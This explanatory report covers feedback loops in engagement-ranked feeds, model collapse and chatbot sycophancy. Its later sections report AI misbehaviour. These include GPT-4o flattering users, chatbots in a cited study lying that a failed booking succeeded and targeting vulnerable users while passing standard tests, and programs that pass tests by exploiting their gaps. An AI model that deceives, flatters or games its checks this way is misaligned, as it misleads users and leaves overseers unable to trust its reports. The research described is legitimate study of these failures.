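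The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's US users as a whole. GPT-4's ratings of the same tweets gave similar results, which makes it less likely that readers' own prejudices produced the differences. The study is strong evidence that engagement ranking changed what people saw and how they felt just after reading it. But the researchers examined each feed at a single moment, so they could not observe a feedback loop.

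### Writers who adapt to the ranking

Milli and colleagues point out that their comparison may understate the long-run effect. If writers notice that angry tweets reach more people, they may write more of them, and those tweets would then appear in the chronological feed too.

Comparing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one on a single day could understate the effect of ranking. Suppose writers partly imitate what they see, so that each month the share of hostile posts they write is 6% plus 0.4 times the share in their feeds. With chronological feeds, people see hostile posts as often as others write them, and the share settles at 10%. If engagement ranking shows hostile posts 1.5 times as often as people write them, the loop gain rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the share settles at 15% of posts written and 22.5% of posts seen. A researcher who compared the two feeds at that point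 would find 22.5% against 15%. The full effect of ranking is larger, 22.5% against 10%, because ranking has also raised the share in the chronological feed from 10% to 15%.

Internal documents from Facebook contain some evidence of this second loop. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and relatives. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (*Wall Street Journal*, 2021) describes the results, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. Under the new formula a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30. A holiday photo with 20 likes would score 20 points, while a political post with 2 likes, 3 angry reactions and 4 long comments would score 137.

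Facebook's researchers warned colleagues that misinformation and toxic or violent posts were unusually common among reshares. They also reported complaints from European political parties. One party in Poland estimated that the ranking change had shifted its posts from an even split between positive and negative to 80% negative. This is closer to evidence of a loop than anything in the Twitter study, because the party describes changing its posts in response to the ranking. But the estimate is the party's own, and a party has reason to blame an algorithm for negative campaigning that it chose.

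*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus, *Washington Post*, 2021) describes more controlled internal evidence from Facebook. The company's data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. In September 2020 Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in its ranking. People then saw less misinformation and graphic violence but used Facebook as much as before, so engagement evidently did not depend on counting those reactions. The documents do not show whether writers became less angry in response.

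Facebook replied that partisan divisions had grown for decades before it existed and that a ranking change did not cause them. Lars Backstrom, one of its engineering executives, said that people will exploit any such system in some way and that the company had a team to find and reduce these problems. Neither reply contradicts the internal findings, which were about the posts people saw and wrote, not the origin of political division.

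### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began attacks that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that people had used Facebook to spread hatred in a country where Facebook was the internet for most users. They called the company's response slow and ineffective. They did not determine how far posts had led to violence, but called for an independent examination of that question. They also regretted that Facebook had not given them figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

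Facebook could have contributed to the violence in Myanmar by hosting material that incited it, by failing to remove that material, or by promoting it. The evidence for the first two is strong. Paul Mozur of the *New York Times* reported in 2018 that Myanmar's military had run a covert operation on Facebook involving hundreds of people. Steve Stecklow of Reuters reported the same year that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for the company spoke Burmese. Facebook acknowledged in November 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

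Amnesty International made the case for the third in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), which argues that Facebook's algorithms actively amplified and promoted hatred of the Rohingya. Much of its evidence comes from internal documents about how Facebook worked in general. In 2016, for example, company researchers whose work focused on Germany attributed 64% of the times people joined extremist groups to Facebook's own recommendation tools. More specific evidence comes from a video of an anti-Rohingya monk that, according to Amnesty, got over 70% of its views from suggestions of what to watch next, though this shows algorithmic promotion of only one video.

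Nobody outside the company can say how much smaller the audience for hatred would have been in 2017 without ranking. The causes also multiply each other's effects. If ranking tripled the number of people who saw a post each hour, and slow moderation left the post up ten times as long, its audience would be thirty times as large, and fixing either problem would have removed most of that audience. The 2018 change to the formula came too late to contribute to the attacks, but Facebook was already ranking posts partly by engagement when they happened.

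The UN investigators' findings therefore establish that users were exposed to hateful posts and that Facebook responded poorly. Amnesty's evidence makes a feedback loop in ranking plausible, because hateful posts drew reactions and Facebook used reactions to decide which posts to distribute, but it does not measure one.

### Mental health

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. At her inquest in September 2022, the court heard that she had liked, saved or shared 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, 2,100 of which concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He found that the content had contributed more than minimally to her death, and that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances produced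 binge periods of material, some of which she had not requested.

An inquest examines a single death, so it cannot show what would have happened with a different feed. Still, the coroner officially found, after hearing evidence from company executives, that recommendations were part of the harm. This finding comes closer to describing a feedback loop than most evidence on mental health does, although nobody measured how her recommendations changed after each post she liked.

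Larger studies can measure average effects, but they usually test a whole platform instead of its ranking. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of US adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, and their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. In a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, which Allcott and colleagues published in 2025, six weeks without Facebook improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.04.

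In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared US colleges that already had Facebook with colleges still waiting for it during its gradual rollout from 2004. They estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. They attribute this mainly to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook reached these colleges before it launched News Feed in September 2006, so the harm they found occurred without an engagement algorithm, though a ranking loop could add to such harm.

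#### The dispute over effect sizes

Researchers disagree about whether effects of this size matter and whether the average is the right thing to measure. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Jonathan Haidt, Jean Twenge and others reply that this analysis mixes social media with television and other screens, and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation closer to 0.15 to 0.2, which would explain 2% to 4% of the variation. All of these figures are correlations, and unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time online.

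Experiments have not settled whether social media use harms mental health. *Do social media experiments prove a link with mental health* (Ferguson, 2024) combined 27 experiments and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch object that Ferguson pooled breaks from social media of a day or less with breaks of several weeks. A short break may capture only the discomfort of stopping, and they argue that the longer experiments show benefits.

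A small average effect can also include large effects on a few people. An average improvement of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that everyone feels very slightly better without a platform, or that one person in twenty feels better by a full standard deviation and the rest feel the same. Feedback loops make the second pattern more likely, because a feed that adapts to behaviour will send the most distressing material to those who linger on it. Most experiments have recruited adults, so they provide little evidence about the small group of vulnerable teenagers whom most of the lawsuits concern.

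### US verdicts and settlements

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in how they designed and ran their platforms, and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and found that both companies had failed to warn users adequately. Both announced appeals. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict in June.

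The verdict is weak evidence about ranking. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains that jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos the plaintiff saw, because Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, shields platforms from liability for what their users publish. Her lawyers relied instead on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. These keep people in a feed longer, which gives an algorithm more behaviour to learn from. But because jurors had to ignore what she saw, they could not decide whether her recommendations had become more harmful as she used the platforms.

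They also needed to find only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor, not that the platforms were the only cause. Meta blamed her turbulent home life, and YouTube produced records showing she watched its short-video feed for an average of one minute a day.

In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking consumer protection laws. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million after ruling that the company had created a public nuisance, partly through addictive algorithms. Meta said it would appeal. The judge did not order changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech as reasons he could not.

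WTOP News' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) describes the same ruling as an order to reduce addictive features. The two accounts are compatible if the phrase refers to measures such as the cap on the hours that people under 17 can spend on Meta's platforms. In engineering terms the cap is a limiter. It restricts how long a loop can run each day without weakening the loop. (A separate New Mexico order in October, for $25 billion, concerns privacy and content moderation, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).)

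Most other cases have ended in settlements, which establish no facts about how a feed works. Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok's parent company paid about $27 million to a Kentucky school district with 1,600 pupils, according to CNA's *Social media companies pay $27 million to settle Kentucky school district’s lawsuit*. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every US state and territory and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. Of that, $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. The second Los Angeles trial ended in early November when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled. The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people. Thousands of claims are still pending.

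### The European Commission and the For You feed

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and it lets the European Commission ask for changes to ranking. The Commission has made three relevant accusations in 2026. On 6 February it accused TikTok of addictive design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised recommender. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. The Commission relied on TikTok's own risk assessments and internal data, published research and interviews with experts. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

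In July the Commission made a similar accusation against Meta. It wants Facebook and Instagram to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, according to *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both accusations are mainly about how long people stay on the platforms.

The third accusation, made on 6 November, concerns a feedback loop in For You, TikTok's main feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more the feed recommends similar videos. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image, and says that TikTok did not properly assess the risk or do enough to reduce it.

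TikTok has a "not interested" button, but the Commission objects that the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than an explicit request to see less of something, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. Suppose each video watched to the end adds 1 point to a topic's score and a tap on the button removes 5. Someone who watches ten videos about weight loss to the end and taps once still raises that topic's score by 5 points. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

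TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users direct control over what they see, according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The company can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of the company's annual revenue. The February finding was also still preliminary at that point, and no final decision against Meta had been reported.

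In its November finding, the Commission alleges a feedback loop but does not prove one. Its summary gives no figure for how quickly distressing videos accumulate in a feed or at what level they stop. The share of videos about sadness might, for example, rise from 5% to 15% and then level off. A runaway increase would require the extra videos to change the user's preferences, or to worsen the user's mood and so make such videos harder to skip.

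Removing viewing time from the ranking would weaken the loop for people who watch upsetting videos without wanting more of them, but it would do less for people who also like and save them. Molly Russell had liked, saved or shared all 2,100 posts the inquest counted, and a recommender that ignored viewing time could still have used those actions to recommend more. To protect someone in her position, a platform would have to limit how much of this material it recommends, even to users who appear to want it.

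## Models trained on the output of models

A recommender influences its later training data by choosing what people see, while a generative model produces text or images that can become training data. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a website and a developer later collects the page, the answer becomes training material for a newer model. Training successive generations of models on earlier models' output can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy.

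Accidental training on model output predates chatbots. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) reports that Google researchers began to watermark the output of their translation software because they worried about training it on its own translations from the web. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day, which *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) cites as a thousandth of all the words humanity produces. Altman's figure is old, and it doesn't measure how much text reaches training sets, because many answers stay in private chats and developers filter the pages they collect. People also choose which answers to publish, and *Technohybridism* (2026) contrasts this human selection with the closed loop of a laboratory experiment.

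Developers also generate training data on purpose, with tools such as the NVIDIA framework described in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026). TinyStories, a well-known synthetic dataset, contains children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and very small models trained on it can write coherent English. This isn't a feedback loop, because the small models' output isn't used to train GPT-4.

### A hundred samples at a time

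Suppose the real data are people's heights, which follow a bell curve, and a "model" is just a mean and a variance. Someone fits the model to 100 real heights, draws 100 new heights from the fitted curve, fits a second model to those, and so on. The variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, so on average the variance comes out too small by one part in 100:

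E[v(t+1)] = (1 − 1/100)·v(t)

After 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by 99 instead of 100. The correction removes the average loss but doesn't prevent collapse. Each generation now multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the starting variance. After 100 generations the median run has about 36% of its original variance, while a few runs with very high variance keep the average at 100%. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that, even with the correction, the variance still shrinks to zero if the process runs for long enough.

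Now suppose each generation keeps all the earlier heights and adds 100 new ones. At step k the new batch makes up 1/k of the data, so its sampling error moves the overall mean 1/k as far. The expected loss of variance is proportional to the square of that movement, so it is 1/(100k²) of the current variance. This is 0.25% at the second step and 0.01% at the tenth.

| Generation | Expected variance, data replaced | Expected variance, all data kept |
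|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98.4% |

When all data is kept, the variance never falls below 99% of the first fit's variance. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove a more general limit in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. If the first model is trained on n real samples, the expected shortfall in variance never exceeds 2/n of the true variance, however much generated data later generations add. In this case, the limit is 2%.

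### Drift without amplification

*Model Collapse* (2026) discusses the process under the heading of positive feedback, but the loop gain in the height example does not exceed 1. If one generation's mean is 1 centimetre too high, the next generation's mean will on average also be 1 centimetre too high, so the gain is 1 for the mean, and it is 0.99 for the variance. Old errors therefore persist almost unchanged, and each new sample adds another.

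Genetic drift is a closer comparison. In a small population, chance determines which parents' genes reach the next generation, so populations on isolated islands each lose genetic variety and become different from one another. The same thing happens if 1,000 people each run the height example for 100 generations. On average, each run loses 63% of its variance, and an equal amount appears as variance between the runs' means.

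Text can lose rare phrases when models are trained on the output of other models. A phrase that occurs in one of 100 documents has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 100 documents drawn at random. If it is absent, later samples drawn from those documents can't bring it back. A larger dataset protects common phrases, but a phrase that occurs once in a billion documents still has a 37% chance of being absent from the next billion. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real language models can recombine what they learn and may produce a phrase they have never seen. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also attributes collapse mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

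### When models exaggerate their data

The loop gain can exceed 1 if developers favour a model's most likely outputs over a representative sample. Many language models have a setting called temperature that controls this. At a temperature of 1, the software picks words in proportion to the model's probabilities. At 0.3, it raises the odds between any two words to the power 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If the model gives one word a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%, the first word then appears 79% of the time. If the next model learns that ratio and developers sample from it in the same way, the share rises to 99%. Unlike sampling error, this positive feedback has a consistent direction.

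Taori and Hashimoto studied how such loops amplify an existing bias. Their example is a set of photographs of female healthcare workers who could be doctors or nurses. If people labelled two-thirds of them as nurses, a model that always gives the most likely label will label all of them as nurses. A model that samples its labels will label two-thirds of them as nurses, leaving the proportion in the data unchanged.

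Suppose people label m new photographs each round and the model labels k. If no model exaggerates the bias in its training data by more than δ, Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total exaggeration stays below

δ·(m + k)/m

If s is the model's share of the new labels, the limit equals δ/(1 − s), the formula for amplification in a loop with gain s. The limit is five times δ when the model supplies 80% of the labels and twice δ when it supplies half.

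They tested this on photographs of activities in which women made up 60% to 80% of the people labelled. The average was about 70%, but the first model labelled 90% of people female. After 16 rounds of retraining, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Most of the exaggeration was therefore present before any feedback, which then raised the female share close to 100%. For activities with mostly male labels, the female share fell.

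The method of choosing outputs mattered for text too. Taori and Hashimoto had a small language model, GPT-2, complete sentences and counted repeated quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with a method close to random sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation.

### The experiment that made collapse famous

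A paper by Shumailov and colleagues, published in *Nature* in July 2024, made model collapse widely known. They fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For every passage of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model then generated the next 64. The researchers fine-tuned the next generation of the model on this output, which was the same size as the original dataset.

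The experiment measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among at each token, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

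The text deteriorated visibly in the first setting. The first model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a garbled passage about architecture. The ninth-generation model continued the same prompt with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The experiment doesn't isolate sampling error, because Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which had made repetition worse in Taori and Hashimoto's tests. They penalised repeated phrases to check whether repetition alone explained the damage, and the models did even worse. But the penalty also forced the models to choose less likely words, so that test doesn't separate the two causes either.

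The measured loss also didn't grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in a 2023 version of the work, perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They also show that the error in the paper's bell-curve theorem grows because the mean drifts away from its true value. Rare values disappear in the same process, but their disappearance doesn't cause that growth.

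### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that the early experiments had mostly discarded old data after each generation. The researchers trained series of small language models from scratch on TinyStories, either replacing the previous dataset with each new one or adding the new one to all the earlier data. The table gives the models' loss on test stories, where a rise of 0.69 doubles the perplexity.

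| Model and sampling | First model | Fourth, all data kept | Fourth, data replaced | Tenth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, temperature 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Same model, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, temperature 1 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not reported |

Replacing the data made every model worse. The decline was much faster at low temperature, as one would expect if favouring likely words adds amplification to the drift. Keeping the data prevented the decline even at low temperature. The larger volume of data doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers replaced the data but generated enough new text to match the size of the growing dataset, the fourth GPT-2 model still had a loss of 2.18.

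They found the same pattern in a mathematical model of linear regression. If each generation's data replaces the previous data, the error after n generations is n times the first generation's. If all the data is kept, the error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first generation's, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The denominators are squares for the same reason as in the height example. If the data is replaced by ever larger datasets, the multiple is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but has no limit.

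The models trained with all data kept also trained for longer, since each made one pass through a larger dataset, so their lower loss doesn't show that generated stories are as good as real ones. A test on a fifth of TinyStories suggests how much the extra training matters. One pass through the real stories gave a loss of 2.56. The fourth model with accumulated data, which trained on four times as much text, reached 2.28, while three passes through the original stories alone reached 1.99. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulating synthetic data produces a worse final model than training only on real data.

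Accumulation was less successful with images of faces, where it greatly slowed the rise in error for one type of image generator but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. The model could still reconstruct photographs of people with glasses, so it had kept some ability to represent them even though it seldom generated them. A person who judged the model by its typical output would miss that ability, and a new model trained on that output would have few examples of glasses to learn from.

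### Which setting matches practice

The dispute is partly about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight meanings of "model collapse", including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare data. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

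Schaeffer and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume developers will replace their old data with model output, because nobody deletes the web after training a model and leading laboratories already hold large collections of older text. The training data for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens in the first version to 2 trillion in the second and 15 trillion in the third. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable only for models that train exclusively on synthetic data.

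"Accumulation" is also inexact, because developers select from the data they have collected, and old data can remain in an archive without entering the next training set. Schaeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. The error appeared to stabilise, but at the time nobody had proved that it must.

The web also gains new human writing, which developers can't reliably distinguish from generated text. Turgeman and Tirer analysed this case for a bell curve, in which each new batch mixes real and generated samples without labels. They prove that the estimates eventually approach the truth if the share of real samples stays above some fixed level above zero, however low, or even if it falls towards zero slowly enough.

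The error can shrink very slowly when most of the data is generated. When less than half of each new batch is generated, halving the mean's squared error requires about twice as much data, the same as with real data alone. When 90% is generated, it requires 32 times as much, and at 99%, about a quadrillion times as much. Detecting and removing generated text therefore helps most when such text is the majority but some real text is still arriving.

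Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on small photographs. With some real images in every batch, each later model did better than the first. The models trained without real images never improved on the first, but their quality didn't deteriorate without limit. When most of the new images were model-generated, improvement stopped after a while, which the theory doesn't predict. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that a larger model or better training might fix this.

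Neither result shows what happens to rare phrases or minority dialects, because a bell curve contains neither. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some of this rare material, though they don't know how much or how quickly. They also estimate that developers could train trillions of models before the onset of total collapse, in which a single output remains. But a phrase that occurs once in the data could disappear in the first generation.

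*Model Collapse* notes that researchers have observed collapse chiefly in experiments, and Turgeman and Tirer point out that commercial models keep improving dramatically. This is good evidence against a general breakdown so far, but weaker evidence about rare material, because an average score can rise while performance on unusual text falls. Newer models also tend to be trained with more computing power and better data. To isolate the effect of generated text, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with generated web pages and one without, and test both on rare human writing.

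### Training on checked answers

Training a model on its own output can also improve it, if an external check determines which outputs to keep. In the genetic comparison, this check adds natural selection to drift. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of maths problems. Training it on 1,000 of its own answers, 200 right and 800 wrong, should not improve it. If the developers know the solutions and keep only the 200 right answers, the next model will probably solve more. If each round doubled the odds of a right answer, the success rate would rise from 20% to 33%, then 50%, 67% and 80%.

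Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, can use the same kind of check. A developer can test programs that the model writes or have software verify each step of its proofs, then reward the outputs that pass. In self-play, a chess program plays both sides and learns from the results. As it improves, so does its opponent, which gives it harder games to learn from. This is also positive feedback, but the rules of chess determine who won, not the program's own judgment.

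The outside information in these cases is the verdict on each attempt. When a model succeeds 20% of the time, a verdict carries 0.72 bits on average, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If the model always succeeds or always fails, the verdict carries no information because it is predictable. Developers therefore have to keep supplying problems that the model solves only some of the time.

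Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, describe a case in which a language model repeatedly revised an abstract using only its own criticism. Apart from small random edits, which continued, the changes shrank by about 60% per round. Wu and colleagues caution that one series of drafts can't show whether different starting drafts would lead to the same result. A draft that has stopped changing may also still be wrong. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that self-revision routinely stalls within a few rounds, and that models often fail to correct an error even when told where it is.

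An outside check can introduce a bias. Suppose 20% of the programs a model writes are correct, and another 5% are wrong but exploit a gap in the tests. Both kinds pass, so a fifth of the programs the developers keep are wrong. If training favours the two kinds equally, the model could eventually pass every test while a fifth of its programs remained wrong. If the exploit is easier to learn than a correct solution, the share of wrong programs could be much higher. More rounds of training wouldn't reveal the problem, because the pass rate would keep rising. The developers would need better tests or another way to find out what the programs do.

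## Chatbots that adapt to their users' approval

Software cannot check advice about a family quarrel the way it can check a proof or a program, so developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of such answers. People often rate agreement highly, so this training encourages sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should put his savings into a café, and it praises the plan. That reply can affect later ones through three loops, each of which changes something different.

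| What changes | How the reply returns as input | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights (the numbers set in training) | He gives the reply a thumbs-up, and the developer trains on it | Until the developer replaces the model |
| The text of the conversation | The model reads its own praise before it writes the next reply | Until he starts a new conversation, or longer if the chatbot stores memories |
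| His beliefs | He grows surer of the plan and describes it more favourably | Mostly unknown |

A new conversation clears the text, but it leaves the weights and the man's opinion of his plan as they were.

### Training on ratings

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 75% of flattering replies and 60% of candid ones, and a developer trains each new model to imitate the replies that received one. Each round multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by 75/60, or 1.25. If 10% of the first model's replies are flattering, the share reaches 51% after ten rounds and 91% after twenty, even though users' tastes stay the same. If a separate check discards a quarter of the flattering replies, the multiplier falls to 0.94 and flattery slowly declines, but if the check discards only 15%, the multiplier is 1.06 and flattery still spreads.

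In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

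The model did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response. The trial was unlikely to expose the sycophancy because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, which had helped to cause it.

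The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first public statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

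The episode is good evidence that training on real users' ratings can contribute to sycophancy, though OpenAI did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It covers only one cycle of the feedback loop. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic model within days and does not describe training a successor on the ratings it received.

### Simulated users who are easy to please

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the training loop many times, starting with a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, and the researchers retrained it on those users' ratings.

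Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users rated the chatbot poorly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for drug use, violence or theft, and the chatbot learned to give it.

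The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change after training. An average over all users hides this targeting, because a test on 500 randomly chosen users would include only about ten of the vulnerable ones. Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer, while a user's messages reveal a good deal about that user.

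Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it did improve the models' test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying but steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

Chatbots trained in these simulations can score better by influencing their users, as can recommenders trained on long-term engagement. The simulations show what happens when a chatbot is trained on feedback that rewards harm, but not how many real people would give such feedback. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic.

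### A conversation that feeds on itself

A chatbot can also drift during a single conversation, without retraining. To produce each reply, the software gives the model the conversation so far, including the model's earlier replies. If one of those replies called the café plan excellent, the praise is part of the input when the man asks whether to sign a lease. His messages will probably reflect that praise too. Stored memory can carry the effect into later conversations. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so in general.

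*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much mistaken feedback can mislead a model during a single programming task. The model wrote a program, software ran it on a set of tests, and the model received one failed test as feedback before revising its work. For 184 problems, the researchers swapped the expected answers of two tests, making both wrong. A correct program then failed only those two tests, so all the specific feedback the model received on it was misleading.

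All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both since superseded), solved fewer problems after revising their programs than at the start. Most models lost the largest share of correct programs at the first revision. GPT-5 often changed its program to satisfy a false test, then changed it back when a correct test failed. Claude's errors tended to accumulate, although it had kept improving with each revision when the tests were accurate. For most models, the most common mistake was to reinterpret the task and write a program that solved a different problem.

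A user who insists on a mistake puts a false correction into the conversation, much as the false tests did in this experiment, although the experiment didn't involve anyone's approval. It doesn't show how much of the damage came from the models rereading their own faulty programs, because the false tests were present throughout. To separate the two effects, researchers could remove the false tests halfway through and see whether the models recovered.

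Training can make a model more resistant. One small model fell from 47.0% to 41.4% correct over eight revisions, while a version also trained on false test results ended at 50.5%, 2.8 points above where it started. But that version did slightly worse on a separate benchmark, and Chen and colleagues think this is because it had become too reluctant to accept feedback. Similarly, an adaptive controller with a dead zone ignores some real errors.

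### Biases that pass from people to AI and back

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people pick up an AI system's bias. Their experiments involved 1,401 people. In the main experiment, 50 people each looked at 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

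The researchers trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 judgements, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. A network can guess more accurately by favouring a label that is slightly more common in its training data, and this helps most when the data are noisy. When the researchers trained the network on accurate labels with a three-point bias towards "more sad", its answers had the same bias. When they trained it on random labels with that bias, it chose "more sad" every time. A model that always gives the most likely label similarly exaggerated the bias in Taori and Hashimoto's photographs.

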